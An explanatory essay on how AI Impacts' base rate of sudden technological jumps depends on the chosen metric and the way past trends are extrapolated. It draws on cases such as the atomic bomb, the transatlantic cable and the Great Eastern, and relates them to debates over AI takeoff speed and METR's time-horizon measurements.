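# How the choice of metric affects AI Impacts' base rate of sudden technological progress

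## How AI Impacts counted sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what would follow. Between 2015 and 2020, its researchers searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, meaning single advances that pushed some measure of progress decades or centuries ahead of its past trend. They wanted to know how often such jumps had occurred in past technologies, because a forecaster can use that frequency, called a base rate, as a starting probability for a new case. They wanted to use it to estimate whether AI progress will follow the existing trend up to human-level ability or jump ahead of it in one step. Critics dispute the resulting rate, chiefly because it depends on what the researchers measured and how they extended each earlier trend.

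AI Impacts hoped that historical cases would help settle a disagreement in the field about how likely advanced AI was to arrive in a large jump. The project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2020), argues that AI arriving this way would be more likely to come earlier than forecast and to bring large shifts in power, and so would be more dangerous. Such a jump would also make it more important to study preparation and warning signs, and less important to study when present trends reach human level.

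### The inference from history to AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. It first argues that a forecaster who knows nothing particular about AGI as a technology should consider a large jump quite unlikely, because AI Impacts had verified only "around five examples" of advances worth more than ten years of past progress on measures that people naturally care about. It then examines eleven arguments that AGI might be an exception. AI Impacts found none of them compelling and so stayed with what it called the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". It added that many thinkers disagreed and that it considered the question open.

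The base rate matters to the second step as well as the first, because several of the replies to the eleven arguments also depend on it. One argument is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things before, yet jumps are rare. Another argument is that a machine must match a human on every part of a job before it can take the job over, and by then it will be far better than a human on some parts. A self-driving car safe enough for all roads, for example, might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that one kind of system replaces another fairly often, so if this mechanism produced large jumps, there would be many of them in history. Both replies would be much weaker if the historical count were wrong and large jumps were common.

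AI Impacts did not count a metric's first rise from zero. When somebody builds the first scooter, for example, the number of scooters goes from zero to one, which equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. Every metric that starts at zero has such a jump, and AI Impacts treated it as separate from a break in an existing trend.

### From a suggestion to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019, after several people had worked on the project in slightly different ways. The researchers first gathered about ninety suggestions of technological change that might have been sudden. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. The suggestions included inventions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and trends, such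 as the height of buildings.

Measuring a trend in a technology requires a metric, the quantity to be tracked. For the cotton gin, the researchers could have tracked the cotton that one worker gins in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injuries among workers. They favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was fairly easy to find. They avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, and gave the number of live fish in Times Square as an example. They dropped many suggestions at this stage because they could not find usable data.

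The researchers next estimated the past rate of progress at each data point. They generally treated the trend up to that point as either a straight line or an exponential curve (growth by a constant percentage), and did not look for better-fitting curves. In doubtful cases they leaned towards the exponential, and when progress seemed to have sped up they usually started a new trend at the third point of the faster run. They then took the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen stretch. Choosing the stretch was a matter of judgement. For example, if a series was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, a researcher might treat it as linear since 1967 rather than exponential since 1900.

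With a rate in hand, the size of the jump is simple arithmetic. For a linear trend it is

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate per year − years since the last value

In the project's example, the last data point was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the development counts as a 95-year discontinuity. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms to find how many years of growth at the old percentage rate would have produced the new value.

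The same calculation applies to a real case from AI Impacts' files, superconductors, which are materials that carry electricity without resistance below some threshold temperature. From 1911 to 1986, the record threshold rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, to roughly 35 kelvin. In 1987, a new ceramic compound, YBa2Cu3O7, reached about 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 141 years. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives a discontinuity of 140 years.

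AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if it came to at least 10 years of progress. Substantial discontinuities were moderate if they came to 10 to 100 years and large if they came to at least 100, so the 95-year example is just short of large. The researchers point out that, because the method subtracts the elapsed time, it registers no discontinuity if a field stands still for a century and then makes exactly the century's expected progress in a day.

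Measuring discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate can also make a small advance look very large if the earlier trend was slow for millennia. Rouen Cathedral, in 1876, was only about four metres taller than the tallest freestanding structure then in existence, but it scored some 300 years because the researchers compared it with average progress since 10,000 BC. To deal with such cases, a researcher judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-formed trend, and those that were are called robust discontinuities. Rouen Cathedral was not judged robust. The Meidum Pyramid was also excluded, although it came out more than 1,000 years ahead, because the Pyramid of Djoser had just broken a trend several thousand years old and it was unclear what to expect next.

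### The totals and the rates

The researchers ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large, and they judged 14 both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14: the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858), the first transatlantic telegraph cable (1858), the second (1866), Germany's long-range Paris Gun (1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge in New York (1931), the first nuclear weapons (1945), the first intercontinental ballistic missile (1957) and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 (1987).

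There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can break several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser counts as three discontinuities, one for each of three overlapping records of structure height. Katja Grace, who led the write-up in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), preferred to count events because anyone can define any number of similar trends, and each would add another discontinuity. Grace also warned that the data were unreliable in places and that small errors surely remained, but would have been surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

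Turning any of these totals into a base rate requires dividing the number of jumps by a denominator, and the project's data yield quite different rates depending on which denominator is used.

| Figure | Value | What it divides |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with a large robust jump | 32% | 12 trends by the 38 studied |
| Yearly rate, averaged over trends | about 0.1% | each trend's large robust jumps by the years it covers, then the mean across trends |
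| Yearly rate, pooled | about 0.02% | discontinuities by all the years of all the trends together |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | large robust jumps by the new data points in a trend, on average |
| Share of progress | 14% | progress made in large robust jumps by all progress in a trend, on average |

The pooled yearly rate is the lowest of these, mostly because a few trends begin with thousands of years of very sparse records, which inflate the total number of years. The gap between 0.1% a year and 14% of progress arises instead because a single jump in a thousand-year trend makes the yearly rate very low but may account for much of the trend's progress. Among trends with at least one large robust jump, such jumps accounted for 38% of the progress.

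Which figure suits AI depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI will jump next year needs a yearly rate. But much of the worry is about whether one particular advance, human-level AI, will arrive in a jump. The share of progress seems to fit that question better, and Grace reads the 14% this way, as the chance that a given level of progress arrives through a large robust discontinuity. "Extremely low" is a fair description of the yearly rate of 0.1%, which comes to only about 1% over ten years, but it doesn't fit 14%.

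### Cases picked for looking sudden

All of these figures come from trends that somebody already suspected of jumping. AI Impacts wanted to learn how easy it is to find large discontinuities and in what circumstances they arise, and did not try to sample technologies at random. It describes the collection as probably "heavily skewed in favor of having more large discontinuities", and offers the results only as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

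Cases went through several rounds of selection, which a contributor to the project described in the discussion under Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post that estimates the rate from a list of technologies compiled without jumps in mind. People first suggested technologies they thought might have been discontinuous, and quick research eliminated the weaker candidates. The researchers then collected data on the rest, did the calculations, and kept the results that were large and robust. The 32% is the share of well-vetted candidates that passed this last step, so it gives no direct information about the much larger class of technologies that nobody proposed.

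The bound could also be too low, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. Sempere also complained that the robustness test excludes jumps that probably happened but were poorly recorded. For example, book prices in England fell steeply after the printing press, but the earlier price series is so short and uneven that AI Impacts did not count the fall as a large robust discontinuity. Picking suspicious cases probably skews the result more than these omissions do, since it affected every trend in the collection, but nobody has compared the sizes of these effects.

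Even with those qualifications, Grace concluded in April 2020 that discontinuities, and large ones in particular, were more common than Grace had thought, "though still not that common". At first, many of the suggested cases had turned out to be smooth, and Grace had taken the difficulty of finding good ones as a sign that few existed. Then better suggestions came in, and the researchers began to find jumps where they had not especially been looking. Some of the increase came from the method, which had become systematic enough to detect departures from the trend that do not look remarkable on a graph. Grace was less sure how much those matter.

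This fits poorly with the common summary that the project looked for jumps and found few. In 2018, AI Impacts had verified about five discontinuities of more than ten years. By 2020, it listed 63 events that had produced such a discontinuity, 15 of them robust. AI Impacts last updated the page with its 2018 argument about AGI on 26 May 2020, six weeks after Grace's post, but the page still includes the "extremely low base rate" and the five or so examples.

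More cases would not answer the main objection to the base rate, which concerns two choices researchers make before they count anything. The first is the metric. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in explosive power for their weight but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness, so whether 1945 counts as a jump depends on which metric a researcher uses. A critic in the discussion under Sempere's post went further and argued that with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, people can make almost any development look continuous. The second choice is the extrapolation, meaning the shape and starting date of the trend against which the new point is compared. In the project's own example, if a researcher decides that progress had recently sped up to 20 units a year, the same leap from 600 to 800 is worth ten years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed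 turns a 95-year discontinuity into a 5-year one, which is too small to be counted.

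## Choosing what to measure

### The atomic bomb by weight and by cost

To compare the atomic bomb with earlier explosives by weight, AI Impacts used the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT that match one kilogram of the explosive. In its data, gunpowder has a factor of about 0.5 in the year 800, and hexanitrobenzene, the best explosive before the bomb, has a factor of 1.85 in 1942. That is a 3.7-fold improvement in 1,142 years, or a doubling about every 600 years. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. This was some 2,400 times the previous record, or a little over eleven doublings, which would have taken nearly 7,000 years at the old pace.

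This result does not depend much on how the trend is extended. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts also tried a straight line and an exponential curve that left out gunpowder, and still found a jump of more than 3,000 years. It attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy that even a crude first weapon was far more powerful for its weight than earlier explosives.

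The researchers then worked out what it cost, in 2014 dollars, to produce an explosion equal to one ton of TNT.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, marginal cost | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, average cost | $111,000 |

The marginal cost is the cost of making one more bomb, about $335 million, divided by its yield of 20,000 tons. The average cost spreads the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, over the nine bombs the United States had built by 1946. Even without development costs, energy from an atomic bomb cost about 60% more than energy from TNT and three times as much as energy from ammonium nitrate. Large savings came only later, with AI Impacts very roughly estimating $400 a ton for an American plan of 2013.

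The cost data are weak. The $335 million figure comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission whether he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot answered "About $25 million", in 1945 dollars. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, while the atomic figure covers a finished bomb. If the casing, fuse and assembly added 60% to the cost of a TNT bomb, the two weapons would have cost the same per ton. If they made the TNT bomb ten times as expensive, the atomic bomb would have cost about a sixth as much per ton.

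Whether a sixfold gain would count as a discontinuity depends on how fast explosives had been getting cheaper, and AI Impacts had no long price series to calculate that from. It concluded only that the bomb did not clearly improve cost-effectiveness, which is a weaker finding than a smooth trend.

Cost per explosion, which critics sometimes name instead of cost per ton, has no smooth trend either. One atomic explosion cost about $335 million, while filling a bomb with a ton of TNT cost about $10,500, so the atomic bomb was some 30,000 times more expensive per explosion.

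Military planners presumably cared less about energy per dollar than about destruction per dollar, or the chance of winning the war. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that a single plane can deliver an atomic bomb, while delivering the same energy in small bombs takes many planes and crews, which seem to have cost much more than the bombs. With delivery costs included, the atomic bomb may have been a jump in cost-effectiveness after all, but nobody at AI Impacts has done that calculation.

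### The first telegraph cable

How far the first transatlantic telegraph cable was ahead of the trend depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* used a message of 140 characters, and on that metric the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend that ships had set. But the cable, which broke down permanently within weeks, was slow. Queen Victoria's message of about a hundred words took 16 hours, according to PPI, an American think tank. At that rate, 1,400 words would have taken about nine and a half days, roughly as long as a fast steamship took to cross, so a ship was at least as fast for anything longer.

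Other metrics give different results. By one critic's estimate, the time a single signal takes to arrive fell more than ten-million-fold. AI Impacts also tracked bandwidth (the amount of information sent per second) multiplied by distance for all telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years. The 140-character metric is reasonable, since a price or a military order fits into 140 characters, but a researcher interested in newspaper reports could just as reasonably have chosen a longer message and found no discontinuity.

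### Whether some metric is always smooth

The bomb looks unremarkable when measured by cost, and the cable when measured by long messages, so perhaps a defender of smooth progress can always find some metric that did not jump. An anonymous commenter made this objection in 2022, under a post by Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts about patterns in how major technologies arrive. The commenter accused people who study the history of technology of picking the metric and the period to suit their story, and argued that the claim that every invention continues some trend, on some metric, over some period, is almost impossible to disprove and so "explains everything and therefore nothing".

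The commenter then applied the point to AI. The claim holds if AI improves gradually as developers add computing power. It also holds if one AI system repeatedly rewrites itself until it far exceeds human ability, even if this looks like a sudden catastrophe to everyone outside. Each version is only a modest improvement on the last, so someone could later plot the versions on a smooth curve.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports a related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects AI to advance very abruptly. Progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which metric to plot, even if it looked sudden at the time on the measures they cared about. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. The year it rises from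 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but the year it rises from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Researchers later find the right metric and see that the growth rate had never changed. This is a worse problem for a forecaster than the commenter's, because the smooth trend is real but people may discover it too late for it to warn them.

Korzekwa replied to the commenter that the first version of a new technology usually has little practical value, and that the post did not propose this as a law. Korzekwa accepted that the atomic bomb was an exception, and argued that its materials were so scarce and expensive that its designers could not afford the usual series of useless prototypes. By comparison, the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large as the bomb's over other explosives, but trying out designs was cheap, and the first laser was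 not very useful. Korzekwa thought the bomb belonged in the reference class (the set of past cases from which a base rate comes) and should make people more worried about AGI.

Korzekwa's version is a claim about what usually happens, which could turn out to be false, so it is not empty in the way the commenter described. But it depends on a judgement of practical value, which is harder to measure than explosive energy or message speed.

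The commenter's charge also does not fit how AI Impacts counted. A large robust discontinuity on a single metric was enough to put an event on its list of ten, so the bomb stayed there despite its unremarkable cost, and so did the 1858 cable. The freedom to choose metrics therefore probably raised the count, since the researchers were looking for jumps.

The charge applies more strongly to how people use the count afterwards. Someone could accept that the atomic bomb was a jump in explosive power per unit weight, but argue that it is weak evidence about AI because people cared more about another metric, on which it was not a jump. That argument is convincing only if a rule fixed in advance determines which metrics should progress smoothly.

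### Expecting smooth progress where people work hard

Grace suggested such a rule in 2015. Progress may be smooth on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for improvements on those metrics and there are plenty of small ones to find. Grace thought people cared somewhat more about the cost-effectiveness of explosives than about their power by weight, so the bomb gave the rule some support. But Grace again worried about delivery costs, which might make the bomb more of a jump on a metric closer to what people wanted.

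Grace also considered a different explanation, based on falling costs, but it does not fit the history of the bomb. If every possible project got a little cheaper each year, and people started each one as soon as it was worth doing, no project would be a great bargain when it started, because somebody would have started it the year before, when it was already a good deal. The bomb seems to fit this explanation, since it was a great advance and also enormously expensive. But a few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it impossible, so nobody had considered the project and turned it down as too expensive.

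Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explains more fully why effort should make progress smoother. When thousands of people try to improve one quantity, they divide the work into many subproblems. If the result depends on all of them, a breakthrough on one helps only until the others limit progress. If progress on one subproblem can substitute for progress on another, the total is a sum of many partly independent contributions, and the surprises tend to average out. With a hundred equal and fully independent contributions, for example, the total varies only a tenth as much, relative to its average, as each contribution does. Researchers also take the easy gains first, which leaves fewer large ones to find. The plan makes an exception for a big enough change of paradigm, which could replace the whole set of subproblems with a new one, roughly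 as nuclear energy did for explosives.

AI Impacts' data can be used to test how the choice of metric affects the base rate, because the researchers sorted their metrics by how close each came to what people wanted. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is something good that falls well short of the purpose of most work in the area. A performance proxy, such as the amount of cotton one worker gins in a day, roughly captures that purpose. A value proxy, such as the real price of books, approximates overall value, including cost. The researchers also separated metrics of usable products from technical metrics, which concern basic physical quantities such as the intensity of light.

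| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities of at least 10 years | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 13% |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend and all the other metrics together averaged 0.7, a difference in the direction Grace's rule predicts. The three value proxies, which are among these other metrics, had no discontinuities, but they provide very little evidence. AI Impacts' examples of value proxies include the price of books, which has poor early records, and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, which had no earlier trend to break.

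The high figure for product features may also have causes other than a lack of effort. Technical features are also only partial characteristics, yet they averaged just 1.0. More than half of the 73 discontinuities come from records for the size of ships and the height of structures. Korzekwa thinks many of those records were broken because somebody had the money and desire to build something big with existing methods and materials. This partly fits the rule, because it suggests that few people had been trying to maximize size or height, but it also makes these records a poor guide to technologies that need new methods to progress.

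The result also depends on how the researchers classified a few metrics. Their totals imply that they treated all three records of speed across the Atlantic, for passengers, messages and military payloads, as product features. Those three trends supply 16 of the 73 discontinuities. Yet crossing quickly was much of the purpose of a fast ship, and steamships cut the crossing time by a factor of four during roughly the same century in which the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed. Reclassifying the three trends as performance proxies would raise that category from 0.3 to 2.0 discontinuities per trend, and from no large discontinuities to eight. Product features would then have about twice as many discontinuities per trend as performance proxies, instead of about fourteen times as many.

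DeepMind's plan cites AI Impacts' search as an empirical check on its argument, and describes it as a search of metrics "that people were optimizing for". But at least 24 of the 38 metrics were features, and no more than 14 came close to the purpose of the work. People did try to improve many of the features, so they are still relevant, but there is less evidence for smooth progress on heavily optimised metrics than the full collection suggests.

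### Chimpanzees and humans

One of Yudkowsky's main examples of a jump comes from evolution. As Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If steady growth in brains can suddenly produce such abilities, steady growth in AI systems might too.

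Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, answers with a version of Grace's rule. Evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. Once such changes helped survival and reproduction, these abilities could improve very fast. Developers, by contrast, will try to make AI useful, so Christiano expects its usefulness to improve more steadily. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the chief executive had neglected an obvious way to make money.

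In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky first responded that it was unclear why this counted as an answer, since hominids did get better at science and technology quickly, whatever evolution was selecting for. In the later debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky added that evolution had selected humans for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, not for building nuclear plants, and that the resulting abilities happened to be general enough for nuclear engineering. He granted that the curve should look somewhat different if developers aim for general ability directly. But he did not think this showed that an AI with most of a human's generality and a fraction of the impact would have to come first.

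Grace's rule requires that people look for small improvements and that such improvements exist. The disagreement is about the second condition. If general ability needs several components that are of little use separately, even people searching hard for it might find it in one step. The chimpanzee case cannot settle this, because evolution was not searching for that ability. Alexander was persuaded that the case deserves little weight.

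But it does raise a difficulty for the historical count. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in the same comments that the important question is whether new kinds of AI system will improve much more steeply than existing ones from the moment they start working. Soares compared this to Google's search engine, which improved very steeply between not working and working at least a little. Grace replied that Grace usually used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the previous one, and that a leap during a single system's training matters only if it leads to that. AI Impacts can measure such a difference when both systems have a score on the same metric. But if the new system can do something that no earlier system could do at all, the metric rises from zero, and AI Impacts doesn't count such rises.

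## Choosing how to extend the past trend

After choosing a metric, AI Impacts had to extrapolate its past trend. By default, it used a straight line or an exponential curve, and it began a new trend only after two unusually fast advances in a row. It calculated the rate of progress from only the first and last points of the chosen stretch of data, so one odd value at either end could change the prediction.

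Discontinuities were more common in trends whose shape was unclear. Grace counted ten trends that looked linear at some dates and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. The twenty that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. An unclear shape could lead to more discontinuities because new points are more likely to miss the extrapolated curve, but a real jump could also make a linear series look exponential.

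### The *Great Eastern* on two curves

The steamship *Great Eastern* (1858) weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the largest ships of the Royal Navy, which had recently been almost as big as any afloat. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, both in weight and in an old measure of cargo capacity.

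But the navy's ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises so that it goes to infinity at a finite date, in this case in the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend. The navy's ships had no discontinuities, compared with up to eleven per measure on the usual curves.

The arithmetic explains why the figure shrinks so much. On the simplest hyperbola, size is proportional to 1 ÷ (T − t), where t is the current year and T is the year in which the curve reaches infinity. A ship k times larger than the trend predicts has the size expected once the remaining time has shrunk to 1/k of what it was, so

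years ahead = (T − t) × (1 − 1/k)

Ten years before the curve ends, a ship five times as large as the trend predicts is eight years ahead, and a ship a thousand times as large is still not quite ten years ahead. This close to the end, no ship could have counted as a large discontinuity, whatever its size.

The hyperbola fit the earlier data better, but it was a poor forecast. It implied arbitrarily large ships by about 1870, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. A forecaster in 1857 could not have learned any of this from the data on ship sizes.

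### When a new trend begins

The number of discontinuities in land speed records depends on the period used to set the trend. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more when it compared the records with a single straight line through the whole history. When it split the history into several straight lines, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Around the arrival of the first jet-propelled car, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164. A gain of 22 miles per hour equals about twelve years of progress at the first pace and about seven weeks at the second. Grace thought it arguably made sense to expect such well-defined short trends to continue, but considered the changes of pace more basic than either count of discontinuities.

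The second transatlantic telegraph cable (1866) was scored as 1,335 years ahead of trend, although the first cable had already carried messages in 1858. The researchers waited for two fast advances before recognizing a new trend, so they still compared the second cable with the slow progress of the age of ships.

Grace excluded the Meidum Pyramid because it came straight after another huge jump, but the 1866 cable counted as robust. This could be defended on the grounds that the first cable failed within weeks, so ships were again the fastest carriers for eight years. The second cable would then have repeated the first one's leap from ships to telegraphy, and the list of ten events would include that leap twice.

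The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 was also a second advance. A related ceramic had raised the record temperature in 1986 by 26 years' worth of progress, and around this time the pace rose from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. At the faster pace, the 58-kelvin gain of 1987 would be worth about ten years instead of 141, and subtracting the year that had passed would put it just below the threshold. Nobody in early 1987 could have known the new pace, so the old one is a fair measure of how surprising the discovery was, though a worse measure of how unusual it was within the new run of progress.

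This pattern may be common. In 15 of the 38 trends, Grace noticed a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, many of the discontinuities began a faster trend, and a forecaster who sees one should expect fast progress to continue.

### Ships, planes and rockets in one record

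A series can also jump because it combines several technologies. Passenger liners had gradually got faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. They averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, which put them 351 years ahead of the trend.

Planes had been getting faster for years, however. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of trend. But the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles, and early planes flew a few hundred feet. Planes improved in both speed and range for sixteen years before they could cross the ocean and affect the record, so all the gains in speed entered it at once.

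The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the past trend for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. By Grace's rough calculation, a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest plane in the series flew at 288 knots. The first missile to cross was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace pointed out that somebody who tracked rockets and planes separately could have predicted this, because rocket speeds were rising faster and would eventually be high enough for intercontinental flight.

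### How much the robustness test removes

AI Impacts' main protection against these problems was the robustness test, which cut the 39 large discontinuities to 14. The test was fairly strict. Of eight discontinuities in the length of bridge spans, five remained after slight changes to the trend, but Grace accepted only the George Washington Bridge as clearly out of line with earlier bridges. Some cases, such as the atomic bomb's explosive power per unit of weight, hardly depend on the shape of the trend.

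Still, the result depends on one person's judgement. The *Great Eastern* is on the list of ten events, although it is not a large discontinuity from the hyperbolic trend that Grace also described. A sceptic could remove it, along with the second cable and the superconductor. Removing the transatlantic flight and the missile too, because planes and rockets had each improved steadily, would leave five: the Pyramid of Djoser, the first cable, the Paris Gun, the George Washington Bridge and the atomic bomb. Removing the flight and the missile is hardest to justify, since anyone who cared about crossing the Atlantic quickly saw a leap. Even the most sceptical version of the list keeps half the events.

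### Growth that is smooth but very fast

If a hyperbola counts as a trend, growth can be extremely fast without being discontinuous. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such growth "continuous, but fast". Its example is world economic output over the last 10,000 years, which roughly fits a hyperbola. The Industrial Revolution continues that curve, though it looks sudden on a scale of millennia. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, describes AI as another, faster step in the same growth. Someone can therefore expect no discontinuity and still expect AI to transform the world within a few years.

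*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a model in which AI research produces this kind of growth:

rate of improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of AI technology, E is research effort, and β and λ are constants. If AI systems do the research, effort rises with A. If it rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is meant as the point where the model stops being valid, not as a forecast.

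AI could fit years of advances into months and still follow such a curve. A researcher who extended the same data exponentially might count several discontinuities, as happened with the navy's ships. The distinction still matters for safety. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, people might use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones even during very fast growth, provided each system is only slightly more capable than the last. A large gap between one system and the next would probably make that plan fail.

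### Ten years of AI progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

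METR does not convert these figures into AI Impacts' units, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, a year of progress is about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase. A ten-year discontinuity would therefore need about 33 doublings, or a ten-billion-fold increase. From a starting point of 27 hours, the next model would have to complete tasks that would take a person more than 100 million working years.

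| Trend | Doubling time | Gain worth ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive power by weight, 800–1942 | about 600 years | about 1.2% |
| AI time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | about 145,000-fold |
| AI time horizon, late 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 10-billion-fold |

Before 1945, a new explosive only slightly more than 1% stronger than one discovered the same year would have been ten years ahead of trend. A threshold measured in years is therefore very easy to pass in a field that progresses slowly and almost impossible to pass in one that progresses quickly.

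Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the longest horizon from about 5 hours to about 12 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had published forecasts for 2026 in January and by early March considered those for software much too conservative. Yet at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the increase was only about six months ahead of trend. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have been only about two years ahead.

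A commenter on Sempere's post made a similar calculation for computing budgets, at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. If the United States had secretly run an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years, it would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. At the rate computing for AI was then growing, that increase equaled slightly under four years of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted even this as a substantial discontinuity.

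### Rival curves for the AI trend

Choosing a period and a shape is a problem for the AI trend too, as it was for the historical ones. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reported growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That slowdown had not happened by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links a similar acceleration on several measures to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

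The acceleration could be a change from one exponential to a faster one, or the early part of a hyperbola. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that comparison used AI models released up to March 2025, before much of it had happened.

By contrast, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) proposed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might soon level off. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025, and its turning point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve fit the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. However, they had fitted the S-curve to the horizons, while METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms. Errors in hours are largest for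 the most recent models, so those models dominate the comparison, and Ge and colleagues acknowledged that it was unfair. METR had also warned that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

Later models went well past this S-curve. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so METR's measurements of about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and about 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, suggest a ceiling of roughly four hours. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's 95% interval is above that. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks, and the figure of 27 hours comes from new, harder ones, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. But the change of tasks is unlikely to explain results so far above four hours.

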